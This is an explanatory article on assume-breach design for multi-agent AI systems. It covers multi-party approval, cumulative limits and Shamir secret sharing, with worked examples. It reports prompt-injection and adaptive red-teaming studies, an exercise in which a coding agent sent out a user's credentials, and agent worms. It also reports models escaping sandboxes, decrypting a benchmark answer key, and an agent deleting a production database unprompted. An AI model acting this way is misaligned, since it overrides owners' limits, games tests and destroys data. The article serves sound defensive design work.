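# Assume-breach design for multi-agent systems: split secrets and multi-party approval of sensitive actions

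## The premise that any agent may be compromised

Assume-breach design is an approach to computer security that assumes an attacker already controls some part of the system. Because the designer does not know which part, they arrange keys, permissions and approvals to limit the damage whichever part it is. The compromised part of an office network might be a laptop or a server, while in a multi-agent system, where several AI programs share a job, it is one of the agents. The main tools are splitting a secret so that no agent holds all of it, and requiring several parties to approve a sensitive action.

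An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a browser, a database connection or a payment service. Unlike a bare language model, an agent also keeps state between turns and follows multi-step plans (Chu, 2026, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more such agents that decide independently, may hold private information, and affect one another through messages or a shared environment.

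A company might pay its suppliers using three agents. A reader agent opens invoices that arrive by email, a checker agent compares them with purchase orders, and a payer agent holds the bank credential and sends the money. The payer is a single point of failure, a component whose compromise or loss would defeat the whole system. Its blast radius, the most harm it can do if compromised, is all the money the bank lets that credential move. The reader can only read and write text, but the payer acts on that text, so the reader's blast radius may be nearly as large. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call security in such systems non-compositional, meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system.

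### How an agent becomes compromised

An agent counts as compromised when an attacker can influence its outputs, or when it acts against its owner's wishes for any other reason. The definition is deliberately broad because an unauthorized payment does the same damage whatever caused it.

The best-studied way to compromise an agent is prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the agent will read. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online PDF with hidden text that makes an email assistant delete its user's messages. For the reader agent above, the planted instructions could be a line of white-on-white text in an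 invoice.

Malicious instructions can also arrive through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes an internal exercise in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee pasted it into a coding agent. The prompt's setup steps included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences detected nothing anomalous because the request really had come from the user.

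Stealing credentials is a separate way to compromise an agent. The bank can't distinguish an attacker who holds the payer's bank key from the payer, so the attacker doesn't need to fool a language model. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) puts static keys and shared service passwords among the first things an attacker will find when using a model to search the code.

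Tools and memory can also carry instructions. Chu describes malicious tool servers that hide commands in their tool descriptions, which the agent cannot tell from those of an honest provider. A document retrieved in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change what it does weeks later, in an unrelated session. A later investigation may therefore find nothing unusual on either the day of the injection or the day of the harm.

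Compromise can also spread through other agents. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of four agents (a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor) and attacked it partly by planting a forged approval in a document that the pipeline retrieved. An agent with few permissions can this way bring about an action that only a more privileged agent may take. Anthropic's engineers warn of the same risk in their own products. If a system trusts a sub-agent's summary more than a raw web page because the summary came from "us", an attacker who controls the web page gains that extra trust.

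Finally, the model may go wrong without any attacker. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a code repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were running on to decrypt its answer key. Better models make fewer simple mistakes, but they are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. *Zero risk isn't the job*, Anthropic's guide for security chiefs, concludes that an agent that has drifted from its owner's intent looks exactly like an insider attack, which a defence that works only against outsiders would miss.

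### Where the premise comes from

The idea is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, gave eight design principles for protecting stored information. Multi-party approval descends directly from one of them, separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because the owner can put a different person, program or organisation in charge of each key. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. The page was still being taught in 2017, when Levchenko's *Principles* reproduced it in slides for a computer security course.

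Saltzer and Schroeder credited the observation to Roger Needham, who pointed out its relevance to computers in 1973. They illustrated it with the bank safe-deposit box and the military's two-person rule, which requires two people to give the order to launch a nuclear weapon. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* uses the example of a drawer of launch codes with separate padlocks.

Three of the other principles of 1975 also recur in agent systems. Least privilege means giving each program only the access that its job requires. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults mean denying access unless something establishes that it is allowed. The last two effectively specify what multi-party designs call the gate, the ordinary program in front of a resource that checks approvals and allows or blocks each action.

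Least privilege limits the damage a compromised agent can do, and it adds less overhead than a quorum, but it is not enough by itself. However narrowly the company draws the payer's permissions, they must include the ability to send money to suppliers, and an attacker who controls the payer has that ability. Separation of privilege deals with this remaining power, which some agent must have for the work to get done.

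Zero trust turned these principles into a plan for whole organisations. Company networks had long trusted requests from inside their perimeter more than those from outside, but under zero trust a request gets no extra trust because of where it comes from. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as SP 800-207, gave this approach its standard form. Its definition, which ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* reprints, describes granting each request the least privilege needed "in the face of a network viewed as compromised".

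Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents*, a guide the company announced on 27 May 2026, applies zero trust to agents. It condenses the approach into three instructions: trust nothing, verify everything, and assume that breach has already occurred. Its requirements for agents include cryptographic identities, permissions that cover one task at a time, and protection of memory against poisoning. According to jc-aiwiki's *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, a set of notes on the guide, an attacker can compromise one agent and use the trust between agents to reach systems that the first agent could not access.

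The guide's most useful contribution is to test whether a control makes an attack impossible or only tedious. Anthropic had already made the underlying argument in its April advice on AI-accelerated offence. Rate limits, unusual port numbers, extra network hops and codes sent by text message work by wearing down human attackers, who get bored or have to be paid. They do much less against software that can repeat tedious steps at almost no cost per attempt. Hardware-bound keys, expiring tokens and the absence of a network path hold up better because persistence does not help an attacker get past them.

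A quorum that requires two signatures is a hard barrier to an attacker who has one key and no way to influence the agents that hold the others. If the attacker can send text to those agents, and try again each time they refuse, the quorum adds friction, and designers have to measure how much.

### What happens when the attacker can try again

Many early tests of injection defences used a fixed list of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safeguards), most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using reinforcement learning, automated search, gradient methods and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

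Two of those defences are spotlighting, which puts special markers in the prompt to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model stays on task. The success rate of a benchmark's stock attacks was as low as 1% against these defences, but an automated search for new attacks raised it above 95% for both. One successful attack posed as an access check that the agent had to complete before it could continue the user's task, so reminding the model of the task did not help.

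Those were the models and defences of 2025, and things have improved since. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that attacks written by people in a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker, a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams that shared notes, with 320 tries in total. In each of 100 scenarios, a model was given an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session, and text was planted in the last tool result it would read. The attack succeeded if the model made one particular unrelated tool call with the right arguments, such as logging somebody's vital signs.

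The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios when the swarm had 150 tries and in 66% when it had all 320. The other six models, three smaller Geminis and three with openly available weights, resisted in 1% to 10%. Argon's score also depended on which model ran the swarm. At 150 tries, it resisted in more than 96% of scenarios against weaker models, but in 87% when Argon was also the attacker. A resistance score therefore applies to the attackers available when it was measured, and the next model release can lower it even if the defender hasn't changed.

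These numbers do not predict rates of theft, because the team switched off the external filters that normally surround Gemini and tested only harmless actions. A model that will log a stranger's blood pressure might still refuse to make a bank transfer. However, a chain of harmless-looking steps can add up to an attack, which is one reason the team chose such targets.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected prompt injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites and replayed them against a range of agents on 1,024 tasks. Unmodified, the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When an automated attacker could revise the text after each failure, for up to 64 tries, the success rate rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. The study also found that some models flag an injection when asked to look for one but follow the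 same injection while doing a task, so a model that is good at detecting attacks is not necessarily a safe approver.

Even a model that resists attacks well by the field's standards can be compromised. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt in one benchmark, and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. An attacker could make that many attempts by sending 100 invoices to a company whose agent processes them.

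Some defences do hold up against adaptive attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences with an adaptive attacker that was cheap to run and could see only whether each attempt had worked. On an agent that ran the older model GPT-4o-mini, a filter named PIGuard blocked every stock attack but let 28.0% of the adapted ones succeed. Of the five defences that had kept the success rate of stock attacks near zero on that agent, only Progent, which restricts the tool calls that the agent may make, held against the adapted ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also tested Progent and measured 4.2% success for the standard attack and 2.6% for an adaptive one. That test is modest evidence because it used a single hand-written attack template, but its result is what one would expect, since better wording does not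 weaken a rule that ordinary code enforces outside the model.

### When one compromised agent reaches the next

A compromise is more serious because it can spread from one agent to others. *AgentWorm*, a March 2026 study, tested this on an isolated testbed with agents that ran OpenClaw, a widely deployed framework that gives an agent files, a command line and messaging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sets out the design. A single hostile message led an agent to write the attack into its own startup file, run it after a restart, and pass it on to agents it met later. The whole sequence succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, which covered five language models, three delivery routes and three kinds of payload. The success rate was 82% when the attack came as a malicious add-on skill.

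Once the attack was in the startup file, it survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Attacks that travelled as links or skills passed through more than four agents on average, in tests that stopped at five. Warnings in the agents' instructions helped somewhat, and the most specific one cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Blocking the harmful command did not always stop the spread, so some agents did no damage themselves but still infected others.

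How far an infection spreads depends on how many others each agent talks to. *Mind Viruses* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that if each contact passes the infection on with probability *p*, the infection tends to grow exponentially once agents interact with more than 1/*p* others. At *p* = 0.63, two contacts would be enough. The 63% in the experiment is an average over whole attack sequences, not a rate per contact, so this threshold is imprecise, but agents that work in teams generally have more than two contacts. *AgentWorm* (2026) uses its own epidemic model to argue that only changes to the architecture can contain an outbreak, not more frequent cleanup of infected agents.

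Some direct evidence indicates that architecture helps. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 injection routes against a six-agent system and found that four architectural defences together cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Safin and colleagues found that authorisation checks built into their pipeline's structure could contain a compromised agent even after the upstream language models' judgement had failed. A designer who accepts these results considers how many compromised agents the system can tolerate, rather than how to keep every agent from being compromised.

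### Faults, thresholds and quorums

Most of the vocabulary for that question comes from distributed computing. Suppose the company now puts three approvers in front of the bank credential. An approver is an agent, program or person who votes on whether to release a payment. The gate releases the payment when two of the three approve.

An approver has a crash fault when it stops responding, perhaps because its server has lost power. In a Byzantine fault, a term that goes back to 1982 work by Leslie Lamport and colleagues, a component may do anything, including sending conflicting messages to different parties. For example, an approver might send the gate a yes and the audit log a no. An agent under prompt injection counts as a Byzantine fault. Operators may have trouble noticing it because the agent keeps running and answers promptly, so a dashboard that counts healthy servers will show it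 as healthy.

The rule "two of three" is a threshold. A threshold of *k* of *n* means that any *k* of the *n* parties can act together, but fewer cannot. A quorum is a set of approvers large enough to authorise the action. If the three approvers are Ada, Ben and a checking program, then Ada and the program form a quorum, but Ada alone does not.

Safety means that no forbidden action is authorised, so a forged invoice goes unpaid. Liveness means that legitimate actions still get done, so a real supplier is paid on time even if one approver's machine is down. Requiring more approvals improves safety but makes liveness harder to maintain. If any one of three approvers can authorise a payment, payments almost never stall, but a single compromised approver can empty the account. If all three must approve, a thief has to compromise every approver, but any one of them can halt all payments by not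 responding. With a threshold of two of three, one compromised approver can neither authorise a payment alone nor block one that the other two approve. Designers write *f* for the largest number of compromised approvers that a design is meant to withstand, so the two-of-three design has *f* = 1.

### What two signatures prove

When the gate accepts two valid signatures on a payment, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that nobody could have produced them without both keys or altered the amount afterwards. Shamir's secret-sharing scheme gives a related guarantee by splitting a single key among several holders so that too few pieces are useless. Persuasive text cannot weaken either guarantee. However, valid signatures only prove that the keys were used, so an attacker who gets into a machine holding two approvers' keys can sign for both. If the designer has kept the keys apart, *k* valid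 signatures mean that *k* parties took part.

Collecting *k* signatures does not show that *k* parties judged well. A signature on an invoice does not record whether the signer read it, understood it, or followed hidden text in it. People who approve requests all day get tired and stop reading. Language models have a different weakness, since several of them may be the same model looking at the same document. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, that shared models, context or sources can make agreement seem better supported than it is.

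Saltzer and Schroeder argued that requiring two keys protects against a single deception, but they had in mind two key holders whom a thief would have to fool separately. If one poisoned invoice goes to two approvers that run on the same model, it may deceive both. The gate would then receive valid signatures from two separate keys and release the payment.

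## Deciding which secrets and actions need more than one party

A quorum slows down every action it guards, and human approvers tire of constant requests, so designers save quorums for the secrets and actions that justify them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, recommends capping each reviewer's load and leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules. To decide what needs a quorum, designers list everything the agents can reach, rate each item by how much harm it could do and whether anyone could undo it, note who could misuse it alone, and then assign a level of approval.

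This section uses a larger version of the company whose agents pay suppliers. The company still has a reader, a checker and a payer, and a new server agent changes its production servers, the machines its customers rely on. An orchestrator agent divides the work among them. Five approver agents, each with its own signing key, now vote on sensitive requests. A finance manager and an operations manager also have signing keys, but they are not among the five.

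### Listing what the agents can reach

A list built from credentials is safer than one built from job descriptions, because an agent can use any credential it finds. PocketOS, a small maker of booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database this way. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the loss to 24 April 2026 and attributes it to a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

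PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Abdelwahab, writing from Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a volume, Railway's unit of storage. The token covered the whole account, so Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it commands, carried out the request at once. The same deletion made through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours.

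PocketOS's founder, Crane, adds in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had told it to delete anything. The token came from an unrelated file, and Crane had created that token only to add and remove web domains. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume's backups seemed to have gone too, so PocketOS restarted from a copy three months old. The Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Railway later recovered the data and that Crane confirmed this. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a similar loss, also caused by an agent with access to a production server.

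Crane writes that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists tokens that cover only one workspace or one project, though he concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious. They may partly have different limits in mind, since Crane also wanted limits by operation, so that a token for domains could not delete storage.

An inventory organised by credential would have listed a token that could delete any volume in the account, whereas one organised by task would have listed staging maintenance and domain changes, which both look harmless.

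The list should also include every route to each action. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway support thread about another volume that a customer lost that April, an employee explains that the undo window covered only deletions made through the dashboard. A designer who tested deletion only in the dashboard would have wrongly concluded that deletions made through the API could also be undone.

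### Rating harm and reversibility

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The guidance recommends classifying each agent action by its likelihood, reversibility and potential impact.

Likelihood deserves the least weight of the three in an assume-breach design. Many harmful actions look unlikely only because no honest agent would take them, and some agent may not be honest. PocketOS would presumably have thought it very unlikely that a staging task would end up deleting its production database. Likelihood is still useful for deciding which items to fix first.

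Impact should reflect the credential's full blast radius, even if the payer usually sends only $400 at a time.

An action is harder to reverse when the company needs outside help to reverse it. The company can restart a server that it stopped, but it can't take back a payment without help from the recipient or a bank. Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility. Once an agent has committed the company to an outside party, recovery depends on cooperation, contract disputes or the law, all of which are much slower than the agents. Disclosure is usually permanent. Replacing a stolen key doesn't retrieve the customer records that a thief copied with it.

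Designers can sometimes make an action easier to reverse instead of adding approvers. Railway did this after the PocketOS incident, when its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. The delay would probably have saved PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A delay protects less well against an attacker who chooses when to act. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and a 48-hour window that opens then closes on Sunday, when there may be nobody at work to notice.

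### Assigning a level of approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that multiple agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve actions with high stakes. They leave each organisation to decide which stakes are moderate and which are high, but their examples of actions that should wait for a person include resetting systems and deleting critical records.

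They also advise that designers or operators, never the agents, decide when an action needs a human. Otherwise a compromised payer could label a $50,000 payment as routine. In the example company, the gate works out the level itself from facts such as the amount and the destination account.

Human approval has to be required in addition to the agents' votes. If the finance manager were one of the five approvers and any three votes were enough, three agents could approve a payment without her. The company's two managers therefore sign separately from the agents' vote.

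A high-stakes rule of this kind would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if Railway's API had enforced it. Deleting a production volume would have required the approvers' agreement and a signature from a person whose key the requesting agent could not reach, so the token alone would not have been enough. Enforcement in the API matters because the agent already had written instructions against destructive commands, and they did not prevent this one.

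Crane asks for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or getting approval by text message or email. Typing the name would not meet this requirement, since an agent that can supply a volume's ID can probably supply its name. Email approval would also not meet it if the agent can read the inbox.

Approvers also need to know what they are approving. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own past reasoning is weak evidence. But if the agent did make that guess, its request would have described a staging volume, and a busy approver might have agreed. The gate should look up the volume and show the approvers that production depends on it.

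Least privilege would have prevented the loss more cheaply, with a token that worked only for domains.

The agencies' guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. If everyone followed that advice, agents would have few high-stakes actions to request, so the two recommendations are in tension. They fit together better if risk depends on the actions an agent can reach as well as the task it was given. The agencies want safeguards that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activity by itself, as PocketOS's agent did. However, paying suppliers and changing production servers are not low-risk tasks. A company that gives them to agents is going beyond the advice, and its managers should make that decision knowingly.

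### Finding who could act alone

The parties who could misuse a secret or action alone often include some who have no permission to use it. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust whatever it produces. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and can alter contracts and approve payments under the agent's name while the audit log looks normal. Security engineers call the agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

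To find less visible single points of failure that threaten safety, a designer can suppose that all five approvers refuse a serious action and look for anyone who could still make it happen. To find those that threaten liveness, the designer can suppose that all five agree and look for any single failure that would still prevent the action.

The orchestrator is easy to overlook because it has no bank credential, but it may write the summaries that approvers read, choose which approvers to ask, or start new agents. If new agents can vote, a compromised orchestrator can create its own majority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry of agents and rejecting any agent or key not in it. This prevents the orchestrator from adding voters as long as it can't edit the registry.

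A policy engine is a program that decides which rule applies to a request and whether the request satisfies it. The agencies recommend checking every request at a central decision point, which keeps the rules consistent and stops an attacker from relying on an old permission. But anyone who controls the policy engine can approve anything without a vote, and if it crashes, all sensitive work stops. The company can reduce the first risk by having the gate verify the approvers' signatures itself instead of accepting the policy engine's approval alone.

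The secrets store is where programs keep their passwords and keys. If it holds all five approvers' signing keys, its administrator can sign as all five and approve an action alone.

An administrator who can change the quorum rule can lower the requirement to one vote, approve a payment, and restore the old rule afterwards, all without forging anything. Changing the rule should therefore be at least as hard as the most dangerous action it protects. The same applies to edits with a similar effect, such as replacing an approver, raising a spending limit, or moving an action to a lower level.

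This strictness can lock the company out, because if the approvers fail together, nobody can collect the votes needed to replace them. The company needs an emergency procedure, perhaps with sealed keys held by people in different departments. That procedure is also a powerful secret, so it belongs in the inventory.

Finally, the log needs protection because deleting it can hide who moved money. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an agent that installs security patches to clean up the firewall logs "while you are at it", and the agent complies because its permissions allow it. The agencies advise denying agents write access to logs and holding every request to delete log records until a person has reviewed it. A log needs even more protection if the gate uses it to add up past spending, since someone who erases entries also resets the total.

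### When small actions add up

Any threshold gives an attacker a reason to stay just below it. Suppose the payer can send up to $1,000 to a known supplier without a vote. An attacker who controls the payer and one supplier's account could send 200 payments of $950 overnight, a total of $190,000, without breaking the rule.

A cumulative limit counts such actions together. Suppose payments made without a vote can total at most $2,000 in any 24 hours and $15,000 in any 30 days. The attacker can now make only two payments of $950 in a day and 15 in the 30 days, for a total of $14,250. The gate can send the next payment to the approvers instead of blocking it, so an unusually busy week causes delays but suppliers still get paid. If small invoices normally come to about $12,000 a month, they will rarely need a vote.

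The daily limit should cover any 24-hour period. If the total resets at midnight, the attacker can spend $1,900 just before and $1,900 just after. The gate also has to count payments that it has approved but the bank hasn't yet completed. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could each fit under the limit but jointly exceed it.

Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how fast agents act, how much they consume in total and how often they use their tools, set for each agent or each group under one orchestrator. For money, a limit per agent is not enough. If the orchestrator can start ten copies of the payer, each with its own $2,000 allowance, the company's real limit is $20,000, so the gate should apply a single limit to the total paid from the bank account.

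A shared allowance can run out even when each agent uses only what its task needs. Reid and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that draws on one daily pool of credits for an online service. When the pool runs out early, all the agents stall, including those that used little. A compromised agent could use up the allowance deliberately, so that even small payments by honest agents have to go to the approvers. Giving each agent a smaller limit within the shared one makes this harder.

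The limit also has to be current. In an invented example from the same report, a buyer lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A gate that checks the limit at the moment of payment would catch this.

Totals matter for servers and data too. Restarting one of 20 servers is harmless, but restarting all 20 at once takes the service down, so the company might let the server agent have at most two offline at a time. Similarly, an agent that reads individual customer records for ordinary support work could copy the whole database by reading every record in turn.

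Some harmful combinations are sequences of actions that no total will reveal. An attacker could change a supplier's bank details and then let the payer settle that supplier's genuine invoices, all for normal amounts. The company can treat any payment to recently changed details as high-stakes. Reid and colleagues also describe harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Cumulative limits help only if someone has identified the right quantity to count.

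### The example company's inventory

The table below shows the company's decisions. The fourth column describes the system before the company adds any approvals. "Quorum" means enough of the five approver agents, though the company has yet to choose how many that is. "Person" means either manager.

| Secret or action | Worst result | Can the company undo it? | Who could do it alone | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
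| Read an invoice and draft a payment | A false draft | Yes | Reader | None |
| Pay a known supplier up to $1,000 | $15,000 lost in 30 days, once limits apply | Only with outside help | Payer | None within the cumulative limits, then quorum |
| Pay a known supplier $1,000 to $20,000 | $20,000 lost per payment | Only with outside help | Payer | Quorum |
| Pay more than $20,000, or pay to new or recently changed bank details | The account balance | Only with outside help | Payer | Quorum and a person |
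| Change a supplier's bank details | All later payments to that supplier go to a thief | The details, but not the payments | Checker | Quorum and a person |
| Restart a server | A brief slowdown | Yes | Server agent | None, with at most two offline |
| Install new code on production servers | An outage, or an attacker's code running beside customer data | The code, but not a data leak | Server agent | Quorum |
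| Delete a production database or its backups | Permanent loss of records | Only during a delay or from a separate backup | Server agent, or anyone with the hosting token | Quorum and a person, then a 48-hour delay |
| Copy or replace the bank credential | The account balance | The credential, but not the payments | Payer, or the secrets store's administrator | Quorum and a person |
| Delete log records | Hidden theft and false spending totals | No | The log's administrator | Quorum and a person |
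| Change the approvers, the limits or the quorum rule | Any of the above | The rule, but not what happened under it | The system's administrator | Quorum and both managers |

Changing a supplier's bank details ranks above most payments even though it moves no money, because every later payment to that supplier will look legitimate. Deploying new code is harder to rank. The stakes seem moderate because the company can usually go back to the previous version, but it would have reason to require a person's approval as well if the servers running it hold sensitive customer data.

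The rule for the bank credential is the hardest to enforce. Approvals control only the requests that pass through the gate, and anyone with a copy of the credential can send requests directly to the bank. As long as the payer's machine or the secrets store holds the whole credential, an attacker who breaks into either one can take it without approval.

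## Splitting a secret so that no single agent holds it

The company can make its bank credential harder to steal by never storing all of it on one machine. A program called the dealer splits the credential into shares and gives one to each of the five approvers. Any *k* shares are enough to rebuild it. In the examples below, *k* = 3, so an attacker with one or two shares can't recover the credential.

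### Why cutting up a password leaks it

Cutting a password into pieces is a weak way to split it, because each stolen piece makes the rest easier to guess. Suppose a password has 12 random letters and digits, and three agents hold four characters each. An outsider has to search about 3 × 10²¹ possibilities, but an attacker who controls two of the agents has to search only about 15 million. A computer can try them all in seconds if nothing limits its guesses. Cutting also makes the password easy to lose, because logging in requires every piece.

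*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about physical locks. Eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Every possible group of five needs a lock that those five can't open but everyone else can. That takes 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme enforces the same rule by giving each scientist a single number.

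### How Shamir's scheme works

Two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. The dealer picks a random curve whose height at *x* = 0 is the secret, then gives each holder the curve's height at a different value of *x*.

All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means dividing each result by the prime and keeping the remainder. A real credential needs a very large prime, or several blocks that the dealer splits separately, but 97 is enough to show the method. Let the secret be 42. The dealer picks two random numbers from 0 to 96, say 17 and 5, and forms the polynomial

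f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x² (modulo 97).

Approver 1 gets f(1) = 64 and approver 2 gets f(2) = 96. For approver 3 the sum is 42 + 51 + 45 = 138, which leaves a remainder of 41. Approvers 4 and 5 get 93 and 58. The dealer then erases the secret and the polynomial.

Suppose approvers 1, 3 and 5 hand in their shares. Lagrange interpolation, the standard way to find a polynomial from its points, gives the height at zero as a weighted sum of the three shares. To get the weight for one approver, take each of the other two approvers' positions, divide it by the gap between that position and the approver's own, and multiply the results:

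- Approver 1: 3/(3 − 1) × 5/(5 − 1) = 15/8
- Approver 3: 1/(1 − 3) × 5/(5 − 3) = −5/4
- Approver 5: 1/(1 − 5) × 3/(3 − 5) = 3/8

Dividing by 8 modulo 97 is the same as multiplying by 85, because 8 × 85 = 680, which is one more than 7 × 97. The weights therefore become 14, 23 and 61. The weighted sum is

14 × 64 + 23 × 41 + 61 × 58 = 5,377 = 55 × 97 + 42,

so the remainder is 42, the secret. Any other three shares would give the same answer with different weights.

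Suppose an attacker has only the shares of approvers 1 and 3. If *y* is approver 5's share, the same sum gives the secret as 93 + 61*y* modulo 97. Each of the 97 possible values of *y* gives a different secret. For example, *y* = 58 gives 42 and *y* = 93 gives 43. The polynomial for 43, which is 43 + 48x + 70x², also passes through both stolen shares. The dealer was as likely to pick the coefficients 48 and 70 as 17 and 5, so the attacker has no reason to prefer 42 to 43 or any other value.

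Cryptographers call this perfect secrecy. *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* (2026) states formally that, for every secret, any *k* − 1 shares are independent and uniformly random. More computing power doesn't help an attacker, because those shares contain no information about the secret.

The secrecy depends on the modular arithmetic. With ordinary whole numbers, approvers 1 and 3 would hold 64 and 138. If the unknown coefficients are *a* and *b*, subtracting the first share from the second gives 2*a* + 8*b* = 74, and substituting back gives a secret of 27 + 3*b*. An attacker who knows that the coefficients are non-negative whole numbers is left with ten candidates, from 27 to 54 in steps of 3.

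Shamir points out that a scheme with *n* = 2*k* − 1 protects equally against loss and theft. With three of five, the company can lose any two shares and still recover the secret from the remaining three, while an attacker who has stolen copies of two of those three cannot. Protection against loss matters in practice. A lost key share spoiled an election held by the International Association for Cryptologic Research.

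George Blakley published a different threshold scheme in the same year. In its three-dimensional version, the secret is one coordinate of a point, and each share is a plane through that point. Three suitably chosen planes meet only at the point. Any two of them meet in a line, and the secret coordinate can take any value along it. A plane takes several numbers to describe, and Shamir judged the scheme somewhat less efficient than his own.

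### Dishonest dealers and false shares

Shamir's scheme assumes that the dealer is honest. A compromised dealer could hand out five numbers that don't lie on one curve, and the approvers might find out only when they needed the credential. Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check its share on arrival. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) uses Paul Feldman's version, in which the dealer publishes a disguised copy of each coefficient.

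In the small example, the disguise can be to raise 16 to the power of the coefficient, modulo 389. (These numbers fit together because 389 is a prime equal to 4 × 97 + 1, and the powers of 16 modulo 389 repeat every 97 steps.) The coefficients 42, 17 and 5 become 25, 370 and 221. Approver 3, whose share is 41, then computes two numbers modulo 389:

- From its own share: 16⁴¹ = 269
- From the published values: 25 × 370³ × 221⁹ = 269

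The two numbers match because multiplying powers of 16 adds their exponents, and 42 + 17 × 3 + 5 × 9 leaves a remainder of 41 when divided by 97. If the dealer had sent 40 instead, the first number would have been 187, and approver 3 would have complained because the numbers didn't match.

With numbers this small, anyone could recover 42 by trying all 97 exponents. Real systems use much larger numbers, so secrecy now depends on the assumption that nobody has enough computing power to recover the secret. Herzberg and colleagues note that the published values also reveal partial information about the secret, such as its last bit. A variant by Torben Pedersen avoids both problems by keeping the secrecy perfect.

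These checks can't stop a dealer from keeping a copy of the secret. The dealer should therefore be a small ordinary program that runs once, on a machine with no network connection, and then erases its working data. It should not be the orchestrator or any other agent.

A holder can also cheat later by handing in a false share. If approver 5 submits 59 instead of 58, the sum comes to 6 and the bank rejects the credential. Worse, if approver 5 sees the result, it can work out the real secret, because it knows that adding 1 to its share shifted the result by 61. The published values prevent this too, because whoever collects the shares can disguise each one in the same way and compare it with the value it should have before combining any of them.

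### Theft over months, and holders who leave

A credential may stay in use for years. An attacker who steals one share in January, another in May and a third in September has enough to rebuild it, even if only one approver was compromised at any time. In 1979, Shamir suggested preventing this by changing the shares often while keeping the secret the same. Herzberg and colleagues turned the idea into a full protocol called proactive secret sharing.

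The holders add to their curve a random polynomial whose constant term is zero. Its height at *x* = 0 is zero, so the secret stays the same while the shares change. In the example, suppose the added polynomial is 30x + 8x²:

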